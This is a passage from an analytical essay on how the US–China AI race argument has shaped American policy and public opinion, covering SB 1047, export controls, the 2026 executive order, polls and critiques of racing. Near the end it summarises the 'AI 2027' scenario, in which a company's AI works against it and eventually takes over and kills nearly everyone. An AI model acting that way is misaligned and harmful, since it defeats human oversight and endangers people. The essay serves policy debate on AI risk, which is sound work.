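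Reporters could ask officials who cite China equally concrete questions. They could ask Bessent whether the United States had proposed a pause to China, what China had replied, and how long American companies could wait before they lost their lead. Reporters routinely ask for evidence when officials predict what a rival will do about missiles or trade.

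## What the story has been used to justify in law and policy

"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer about policymaking in Washington. Companies and officials have cited the race with China to support opposite policies, some to fight safety rules and others to stop American companies from selling advanced chips. Much of the difference comes from whether they also think AI itself could be catastrophic.

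### The race with and without the danger

Marc Andreessen and David Sacks make the race argument without emphasizing the danger of AI itself. In an essay against AI safety regulation, Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks sees the United States in a potentially existential race with China. Both men fear losing to China much more than losing control of AI. If they are right, safety rules mostly waste time, and selling chips abroad is a way to win. Sacks has argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to build its own.

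Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner describe AI as both a danger and a race. Both think chips sold to China could help a rival build superintelligence, so Amodei asks for tighter export controls and Aschenbrenner for much better security at American laboratories. Someone who believes in the danger also has a reason to accept testing and other rules at home, provided the country keeps its lead.

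Even so, both groups want more data centers and more electricity to run them, and neither wants the United States to pause alone. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, but also that a pause would hand power to adversaries (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy. His hedge fund, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers, now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

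Those who warn that AI is dangerous don't always support rules for it. OpenAI and Elon Musk, for example, have both warned of catastrophe but opposed particular safety measures.

### Zuckerberg and the Senate, 2018

In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned them of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He said the United States would fall behind if Congress restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition. According to Abiri, Zuckerberg's prepared notes called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

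Zuckerberg was warning about China, not an AI takeover, a fear he had dismissed in 2016. That same year he went jogging around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer describes as a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. He seems to have begun warning about China when it became useful to Facebook.

The notes show that Zuckerberg came prepared to use the argument, but nothing in the record suggests that concern about China affected the outcome. Congress did not break up Facebook or pass a general privacy law that year, but it often fails to pass laws that large companies oppose.

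### California's SB 1047, 2024

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the bill would have made companies liable for harm their models caused and required them to have a "kill switch" to shut the models down.

Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In a letter to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) accepted that frontier AI could be dangerous and supported the aim of developing it safely. But it argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters and so belonged to the federal government. It added that a federal framework would help the country keep its "competitive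 advantage against countries like China". OpenAI thus used the danger as a reason for California not to act. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention China. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

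Newsom began his message by saying that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. OpenAI's letter had warned that companies and engineers might leave, and Nancy Pelosi and other Californians in Congress opposed the bill. These are ordinary economic and political reasons for a governor to hesitate. Michigan Public's report said the bill could burden companies "as Silicon Valley competes in the global AI race", but Newsom wrote nothing similar in his message. He may have had the race in mind without saying so. Still, the public evidence suggests that the China argument was present but that other pressures can explain his decision.

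OpenAI made the argument again in an August 2025 letter on California's safety rules. OpenAI (2025) wrote that Chinese companies would ignore state laws and benefit from the burden on American ones. It asked readers to imagine the Space Race if California had tied up its aerospace industry in regulations. Newsom signed a narrower AI safety law, SB 53, the following month.

### The AI Action Plan, 2025

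Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks later said R1 proved that Trump had been right, because Biden's order had restricted American companies without regard to whether China would restrict its own. But the Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous summer, so Sacks was using the race to defend a decision made before R1 was released.

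Three days later Trump signed an order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an action plan. His administration then asked for comments, which the companies sent in March. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, which cited China in support of every policy it proposed. The table quotes some of what three companies wrote, mostly as it appears in Abiri.

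| Company | How it described the contest | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Voluntary partnership with the federal government, relief from a "patchwork" of state rules, fewer copyright limits on training data |
| Google | A "global AI competition" that policy decisions will settle | A federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models |
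| Anthropic | China is advancing toward "powerful dual-use AI systems" | Federal capacity to test powerful models, more energy, fewer barriers to rapid deployment |

Anthropic's request for testing fits its belief that AI is dangerous, but a company that saw no danger could have made many of its other requests. In 2024 OpenAI praised Biden's executive order while arguing for federal rules instead of Californian ones. By March 2025 Trump had revoked that order, and OpenAI was asking for a voluntary arrangement.

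The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, begins with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to Lai (2025), in *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development*, the plan calls for looser regulation, faster permits and more energy for data centers, and urges the government to withhold money from states with burdensome AI rules. It also includes security measures.

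The companies got much of what they wanted, but Trump had chosen the direction before they submitted their comments. The officials in charge also needed little persuading. Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The comments may have shaped details of the plan, but its general approach would probably have been the same without them.

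In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. Abiri notes that the moratorium never became law.

### The postponed executive order, 2026

The best evidence that the race argument changed a decision comes from May 2026. The White House had drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity because Anthropic's Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Under the draft, companies could have voluntarily given the government up to 90 days of access to their most capable models before releasing them. The draft explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI both favored the draft.

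On May 21, the White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American companies down and let China take the lead. According to press accounts that Kahn cites, Musk and Zuckerberg also called Trump.

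On the day he heard the argument, Trump gave it as his reason for postponing the order. That is strong evidence of his motive, but Frazier and Rozenshtein also quote a source who said he "just hates regulation". This would explain the postponement, but not why he signed nearly the same order on June 2.

The main change from the earlier draft was a shorter review period. Under the signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some in the industry had wanted only 14 days. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the shorter period the industry's "latest victory".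 Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found much of the earlier draft in the final text, including its opening language.

So the phone calls seem to have delayed the order by 12 days and shortened a voluntary review by 60. A shorter review makes some sense if Chinese models are only a few months behind, because 90 days would be a large part of that lead. But a developer can still use a model to build the next one while its release is delayed, and the delay gives Chinese companies less to copy. A review could therefore preserve or even lengthen the American lead, and no one raises this with Trump in any of the accounts.

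The dispute mostly divides people who see AI itself as a danger from people who don't. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order, while Sacks and Zuckerberg opposed it. Musk is the exception, since he has warned of catastrophe for years but reportedly lobbied against even a voluntary test.

### The chip controls of 2022

People have also used the race to argue for restrictions. In 2021 the national security commission that Eric Schmidt chaired recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, along with more research money and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI.

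In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Earlier controls had targeted particular companies, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the new ones as a decisive shift to targeting the computing power behind frontier AI. Further rounds followed in 2023 and 2024.

The race argument probably helped cause this decision. The commission had asked for tighter controls well before the government imposed them. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the key work to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. The controls also hurt some of America's most powerful chip companies. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided", and a later round cost it about $8 billion in sales in one quarter, according to figures Abiri cites. The policy is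 therefore hard to explain as a favor to chipmakers, though American AI developers benefited from weaker Chinese competitors.

It is less clear that fear of AI itself influenced the controls. Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford, so he knew the argument well. But the first controls came a month before ChatGPT's release, and the administration's worries about AGI grew mainly afterward, so they are more likely to have influenced the 2023 and 2024 rounds. The US Commerce Department gave a military reason for the December 2024 controls, and officials could have supported them for that reason without ever having thought about superintelligence.

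### Selling chips and holding back models

Under Trump, officials used the race to argue for selling more chips to China. They reasoned that if winning means the world runs on American technology, every chip Nvidia doesn't sell to China is an opening for Huawei, its Chinese competitor. In December 2025 Trump approved export licenses for certain advanced chips.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that the case against those sales depends on superintelligence arriving soon. If it is close, a few months of computing power could matter a great deal, but if it is decades away, strict controls mainly deprive American companies of their largest foreign market. The article is useful for explaining what the two sides disagree about, but it favored loosening the controls on the grounds that AI progress had reached a plateau, which the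 models released since then have disproved.

Money also explains part of the change. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology companies had made about as much as they could under the controls and were looking for growth abroad. Nvidia had the same interests under both administrations, but different officials were deciding whether to listen to it.

Supporters of tighter export controls also still use the race as an argument. In a 2026 analysis published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith calls computing power China's main "chokepoint" and wants Washington to enforce the controls better. He notes that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have named the shortage of advanced chips as a major constraint. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026. Another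 bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that their chips are still in authorized places.

In 2026 the Trump administration even limited foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Kahn reports that the White House also stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Although the administration wanted to win the race, it slowed the release of a leading American model because the model itself was dangerous. The danger was hacking, though, which officials can demonstrate much more easily than loss of control.

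### A "Manhattan Project-like" program, 2024

People have also used the race to argue for public money. In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. One of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military. The journalist Garrison Lovely responded with a post titled "China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race", which Rendall and colleagues cite.

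Of all these cases, the recommendation is closest to what Sam Altman proposed in his 2015 email, and it even uses the same name. But the commission could only advise, and the Trump administration, which took office two months later, had a different idea of how to win. Its plan left companies to build the models and focused on removing obstacles for them.

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the idea of an AI race, once used mainly to oppose regulation, is now also used to justify subsidies, direct investment and export controls that benefit the dominant companies. The theory is that these companies' progress serves the national interest.

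### "When the Chips Are Down"

The most detailed study of these uses is "When the Chips Are Down" (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. One of them wrote the Transformer article. The paper is a history of how technology companies have used the story of a race with China to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. It also traces the people and money that connect those companies to government.

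Researchers find that companies began using the story to avoid regulation soon after China published its AI plan in 2017. Defense companies used it to ask for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. By 2025 the effort included a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, which raised more than $100 million, and television advertisements by a group that Meta funds.

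This history shows who used the argument and who gained from it, but it is weaker evidence that the argument worked, because Palantir might have won its contracts anyway. Anyone studying how companies use the story is also more likely to notice its apparent successes. Nvidia failed to stop the 2022 export controls, and OpenAI failed to stop California's 2025 law, though both could invoke competition with China.

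The paper finds that the Biden administration used the race to justify keeping chips from China, and that the Trump administration then used it to justify selling them. Because the argument can support either policy, it can't by itself explain why a government chose one. Who has access to the president explains more of the choice, whether those people are officials who worry about AGI or investors who want fewer rules.

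Writers have traced the funding on both sides. Transformer discloses that its own main funder also gave money to CSET and RAND, two of the organizations it says shaped Biden's policy.

### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether giving up regulation would help a country even if the race is real. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that each extra month of speed matters more to national security than any risk near-term oversight could reduce, so governments should win first and regulate later. He accepts national security as the goal and tests three assumptions behind this view, mainly with published data, legal sources and the companies' own submissions.

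He first disputes the assumption that a faster country gains a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Cheaper training, open models and researchers who change jobs all help followers catch up.

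These figures are good evidence about products that companies sell, but little evidence about models that a company keeps to itself during an intelligence explosion. The gap can also look too small on tests when both countries' models score near the maximum.

The Regulation Sacrifice also assumes that rules slow companies down enough to matter. Abiri replies that good rules can speed innovation by reducing uncertainty, but he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. A car company can redesign its engine to meet a pollution limit, while an AI company may have no way to avoid waiting for a safety test. The rule that alarmed Sacks in 2026 is a simpler reason to doubt the assumption, since it was a voluntary review of at most 90 days.

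The last assumption is that being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri thinks it brings less, because unregulated AI would make disinformation, biological weapons and eventually uncontrollable AGI more likely. He also sees a weaker version of the Regulation Sacrifice in China. In July 2023 Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, though it kept strict content controls and security assessments. He admits the evidence about Chinese motives is more circumstantial, because the government makes these decisions in private.

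His title, "Mutually Assured Deregulation", refers to how each country's haste can encourage the other's. Samm Sacks saw an example in Shanghai, where she was attending an AI conference when the American plan came out. A Chinese participant pointed out that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

The rapid copying that Abiri describes also creates a problem for him. If Chinese companies can match an American model within months, an American rule that keeps a dangerous ability out of that model will protect people only until a Chinese company releases a model that has it. Some safeguards avoid this problem. Abiri mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon whichever country's AI had designed it. Such a rule would hardly delay AI companies, so even someone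 who fully accepts the race argument has no reason to oppose it.

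## Whether the public accepts the argument

Pollsters have rarely asked the public about the whole argument. They have asked about parts of it, and Americans accept some parts more than others. Most worry about AI and many want their country to lead in it, but most also think it is developing too fast. When asked to choose between safety rules and staying ahead of China, more choose the rules.

### The experiment of 2018

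Polls can't show whether hearing the argument changes anyone's mind. The one randomized test that comes close dates from June 2018, when the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov. They published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019).

Every respondent first read a short news-style passage, which the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* reproduces. It reported that "Leading analysts believe that an 'AI arms race' is beginning" between the United States and China. A quarter of the respondents, the control group, read nothing more. The others read one of three additions:

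- **Stay ahead.** Military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more in AI to keep ahead of China. A leaked memo by a national security official describes China's "21st Century Manhattan Project".
- **War risks.** To stay ahead, both countries may deploy military AI that they can't control, and an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. The passage ends with Elon Musk's 2017 warning about a third world war.
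- **Common humanity.** The same paragraph about accidents, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who thought AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization or a great good.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China on avoiding the dangers, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

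| Addition to the shared passage | Agree: invest more | Disagree: invest more | Average score on investing (−2 to +2) | Agree: cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49.4% | 13.8% | 0.61 | 48.5% |
| Stay ahead | 47.8% | 17.0% | 0.54 | 45.9% |
| War risks | 46.1% | 19.8% | 0.45 | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 0.60 | 51.2% |

Support for military investment was slightly lower among respondents given the message about staying ahead than in the control group, though chance could explain the difference. Only the message about the risks of war had a detectable effect. Zhang and Dafoe write in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on the experiment, that this message reduced agreement with the investment statement by 27 percent.

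That figure is the fall in an average score, from 0.61 to 0.45. It doesn't mean that support fell by 27 percentage points, or that a quarter of the supporters changed their minds. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, Zhang and Dafoe scored each answer from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree", and assigned the overall average to people who said they didn't know. If they had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5 percent. The share of people who agreed fell by about 3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by 6. The summary at the front of their report describes the result better when it says that the message "slightly decreases" support.

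Even this small effect might be partly luck. Three messages and two statements made six comparisons, so even if no message had any effect, there was roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would look significant. The Hawking version contained the same paragraph about accidents but had no effect on support for investment, so perhaps Musk's mention of a world war made the difference.

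### What the experiment left out

The main weakness is that everyone, including the control group, had just read a passage saying that an arms race was beginning, so Zhang and Dafoe could not compare people who had seen the competition frame with people who hadn't. The message about staying ahead may have had little effect because respondents had already read most of it in that passage.

Earlier in the questionnaire, 766 of the 2,000 respondents had also read a paragraph about uncontrollable military AI nearly identical to the one in the war-risks message, before rating the US-China arms race as a policy challenge. These people were spread across all four groups, so the experiment probably understates the message's effect on someone who had not already read about the danger.

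None of the messages contained the argument that AI is dangerous and so the responsible country must build it first. In the war-risks text, the danger comes from the race itself, which is a reason to race less. The survey also took place more than four years before ChatGPT came out, and Zhang and Dafoe call their findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

Their most useful result may be that whether someone wanted more military AI barely predicted whether they wanted to cooperate with China. The correlation between people's answers to the two statements was −0.05, where 0 would mean no connection and −1 would mean that support for one went perfectly with opposition to the other. So a poll in which most people want America to lead is not evidence that they oppose an agreement to slow down. The war-risks message made people slightly more likely to treat the two as alternatives, but the correlation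 in that group was still only −0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

Part of this may come from people who agree with nearly any statement a pollster reads them. Their answers push the correlation up and could hide a real conflict between the two policies. Zhang and Dafoe also write that 29 percent of those who favored cooperation favored investment too, but this is probably the share of all respondents who favored both. About half of all respondents favored investment, so if the figure were correct as written, the correlation would be much more negative than −0.05.

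### How many people want to lead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent of adults think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34 percent think it somewhat important. The share who think it extremely or very important was 56 percent among people aged 65 and over but 26 percent among those under 30. It was also higher among Republicans (54 percent) than Democrats (34 percent).

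The year before, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported stronger-looking numbers. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37 percent gave American leadership a 10, and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. RAND took this as "a resounding yes" to whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. That seems too strong, because a 6 is only one step above the middle of the scale and respondents didn't have to say what they would give up to win. The two polls also don't show a decline, since 77 percent of Pew's respondents thought leading was at least somewhat important.

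RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. RAND interprets this to mean that many Americans want their country to lead because they see an opportunity in AI. If so, much of this support has little to do with the danger-and-race story, in which winning matters because a rival's victory would be terrible.

In Pew's survey, 36 percent of respondents said China was more advanced in AI, only 12 percent said the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Experts, by contrast, generally put the United States a few months ahead. Few voters therefore believe the United States has the lead that politicians warn against losing.

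In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked adults to rate competition with China alongside other goals. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, and 8 percent said too slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) adds that 54 percent of Republicans said it was developing too quickly, though Trump had just rejected a slowdown because of China.

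### When the question forces a choice

Many people evidently call both human control and American leadership very important. Polls that make people choose between the two are more informative, because the argument against safety rules is that the country can't have both.

Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43 percent of respondents and strict regulation for 33 percent, while 23 percent weren't sure. Slightly more Republicans (48 percent) than Democrats (42 percent) chose limited regulation as the bigger risk.

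The polling company Change Research found clearer support for rules. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that in April 2026 a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if they might let China take the lead. A year earlier, a majority had preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, though most voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Swartz's article gives no percentages for these questions, so it's unclear whether the majorities were narrow or large.

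Unlike these questions, one in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* did not mention China. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and its wording favored the standards. The option with standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility to users.

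The mention of China doesn't explain the whole gap between the 70-point and 10-point leads for regulation, because the Napolitan question also differed in other ways. A pollster could cheaply measure the effect of mentioning China by asking two random halves of a sample the same question, including the words about China for only one half.

Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported in Semafor that another poll from March 2026 found more support for safety guardrails and copyright protection than for the idea that America must lead China in technology. The ranking seems to come from separate questions, so respondents may not have had to choose between these goals. The Human Artistry Campaign, which paid for the survey, represents artists and musicians whose work AI threatens.

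| Poll | Dates and sample | Who ran or paid for it | Did people have to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Spring 2025; 2,000 adults | RAND, from its own income and donations | No |
| Swartz | March 23–28, 2025; 2,299 registered voters | Change Research | Yes, rules or competitive companies |
| Jones | Published March 6, 2026; text gives no sample size | Human Artistry Campaign | Apparently not |
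| Napolitan News Service | March 9–10, 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Napolitan News Service | Yes, which risk is bigger |
| Swartz | April 3–7, 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Change Research | Yes, rules or the lead over China |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026; 3,488 adults | Pew | No |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | AP-NORC Center | No |

Even the forced-choice questions pose a milder trade-off than the argument does. In their wording, rules only "might" let China lead, so a respondent who doubts that they would can choose rules without giving anything up. The questions also leave out what would happen if China led. Someone who believes that the first to build superintelligence will rule everyone else faces a much harder choice than these voters did, and might answer differently.

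### Premise by premise

The public largely accepts the danger. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on September 30 that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The figure may be unusually high because the report came three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. In Pew's poll, 43 percent thought it very important to lead. If both figures describe American adults, then between 16 and 43 percent hold both views. Separate polls cannot narrow that range.

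The public seems less convinced that "we" are the responsible builder. In the AP-NORC survey, 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job with it. Confidence in the builders was already modest in 2018, when 44 percent of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to develop AI in the public's interest, and 49 percent had that much confidence in the US military. But these questions don't mention China, and a voter who distrusts American companies might still prefer them to Chinese ones.

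### Seven countries

The largest recent experiment measured what kind of regulation people want. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint design, in which people choose between two made-up proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs, which covered AI in the workplace, policing and war.

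Giving a proposal the aim of safety made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose it. Both proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43 percent of the time, which lowers that figure. When the aims differed, people chose the proposal aimed at safety about 60 percent of the time. The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States, but in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. People in most of the countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference.

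People who saw AI as risky favored safety more strongly than people who didn't. This is some evidence against the idea that fear of AI makes people want to build it faster. However, none of the proposals mentioned a rival, and a person can generally favor safety over innovation but still want an exception for beating China. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs favored safety less strongly than everyone else. Those are the people most likely to work in government or at an AI company.

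### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that presents both the danger of AI and the race to build it in one message and measures their combined effect. The test suggested earlier for news readers would do this, with four groups who read about the danger, the race, both or neither. The danger would have to be AI escaping human control, since a warning about accidents caused by an arms race already implies that racing is a mistake.

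The test could show whether reading about the race weakens a warning, as well as whether danger becomes a reason to hurry. Suppose the danger text lowers support for building faster by 10 points among people who haven't read about the race, but by only 2 points among people who have. Reading about the race would then have cancelled most of the warning's effect. A fifth group could also read the conclusion that the responsible country must build AI first, to see whether people reach it without help.

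The researchers should also vary the question at random, so that only half the respondents have to choose between safety and the lead. They should ask separately about slowing down alone and slowing down if China does too. To have a good chance of detecting a combined effect as big as the war-risks effect of 2018, they would need about 1,300 people in each of the four main groups, compared with about 500 in Zhang and Dafoe's survey.

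## The counter-narrative that the race itself is the danger

Someone who believes that AI could be catastrophic and that companies are hurrying to build it can also conclude that the hurry is the problem. The argument runs like this:

1. Builders who race take fewer precautions.
2. A race between powerful countries makes war between them more likely.
3. Whoever finishes first may be unable to control what it has built.

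So winning would not make anyone safe, and the responsible act is to stop the race or keep it from starting.

People who argue this way accept that AI is dangerous, but they mostly reject the claims that the first builder decides the outcome and that a careful competitor lowers the risk. Their conclusion also needs a premise that isn't on the list, which is that if one party refuses to race, the others will slow down too, or at least won't gain so much that everyone ends up worse off.

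### From a warning about words to a call for prohibition

An early version of this argument dates from November 2017, two months after Putin's remark about ruling the world. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of calling AI development a race from the risks of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety or starting a conflict. Calling it a race can be harmful even before anyone is racing. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

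The argument reached a large audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded, published the open letter that Musk signed. The letter described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" and asked them to pause for at least six months, which no frontier company did. According to the magazine Scandinavian Mind, six months was chosen so that nobody would worry about giving China a head start. So even the best-known appeal against racing took the China argument into account.

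In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts observed that people who fear a world-ending machine usually think of building a safer one first, rather than trying to prevent anyone from building one. In her May 2023 TIME essay "AI Is Not an Arms Race", she argued that either side in a classic arms race could in theory get ahead and win, so each has a selfish reason to keep going. With AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case rushing can be a mistake even for someone who cares only about winning.

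Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, though any sprint might break the ice. Even if Bob is about to run, a second runner only puts more strain on the ice. An advocate of racing would answer that whoever reaches the shore first can stop Bob, which again relies on the claim about a decisive strategic advantage.

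In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities pull in horses is not much of a reason to bring in the biggest one.

*The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark's 2024 criticism of the entente strategy, calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either one finishes, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. This argument rests on his forecast that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He would instead develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, as fast as safety standards allow. Developers would have to quantify the risk of AGI before building it, as regulators already require for jet engines. He expects countries to adopt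 such standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and airplanes. A sufficiently capable tool could still help somebody build the AGI that the standards forbid.

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario with two endings. In both, a fictional American company finds evidence that its best AI is working against it while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending the company carries on, and the AI eventually takes over and kills nearly everyone. In the other it slows down and switches to models it can monitor. Humanity survives, though a small committee holds enormous power.

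The scenario's second ending is an odd example of restraint, though people often read the scenario as a warning against racing. The United States still builds superintelligence first, and it can slow down because it is ahead. This is close to the plan of building a lead and using it to work on safety, although Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not recommend the ending as a plan.

The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025, with a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement mentions neither China nor a race, and it does not explain how to get every country to comply.

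### The Manhattan Trap

Most of these writers dispute the assumptions behind racing, but Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept them and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, one large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that states are rational, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence would do. The case for racing needs both, because a country could accept coming second if the first were false, and its rivals would have no motive to race if the second were.

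Katzke and Futerman then apply both assumptions to China. A Chinese government that shared them would see a nearly finished American project as a threat to its existence and would have to strike before the project succeeded. It might attack data centers and chip factories with hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, hoping to keep the war limited. They cite a war game about advanced AI in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

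They see three ways for the United States to avoid this, and each undermines the case for racing. China might not realize how important superintelligence is, in which case it isn't racing. The United States might hide its project, but the data centers would be enormous, and even the Manhattan Project leaked. China might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because shutting out the spies who would help China keep up also gives it more reason to attack.

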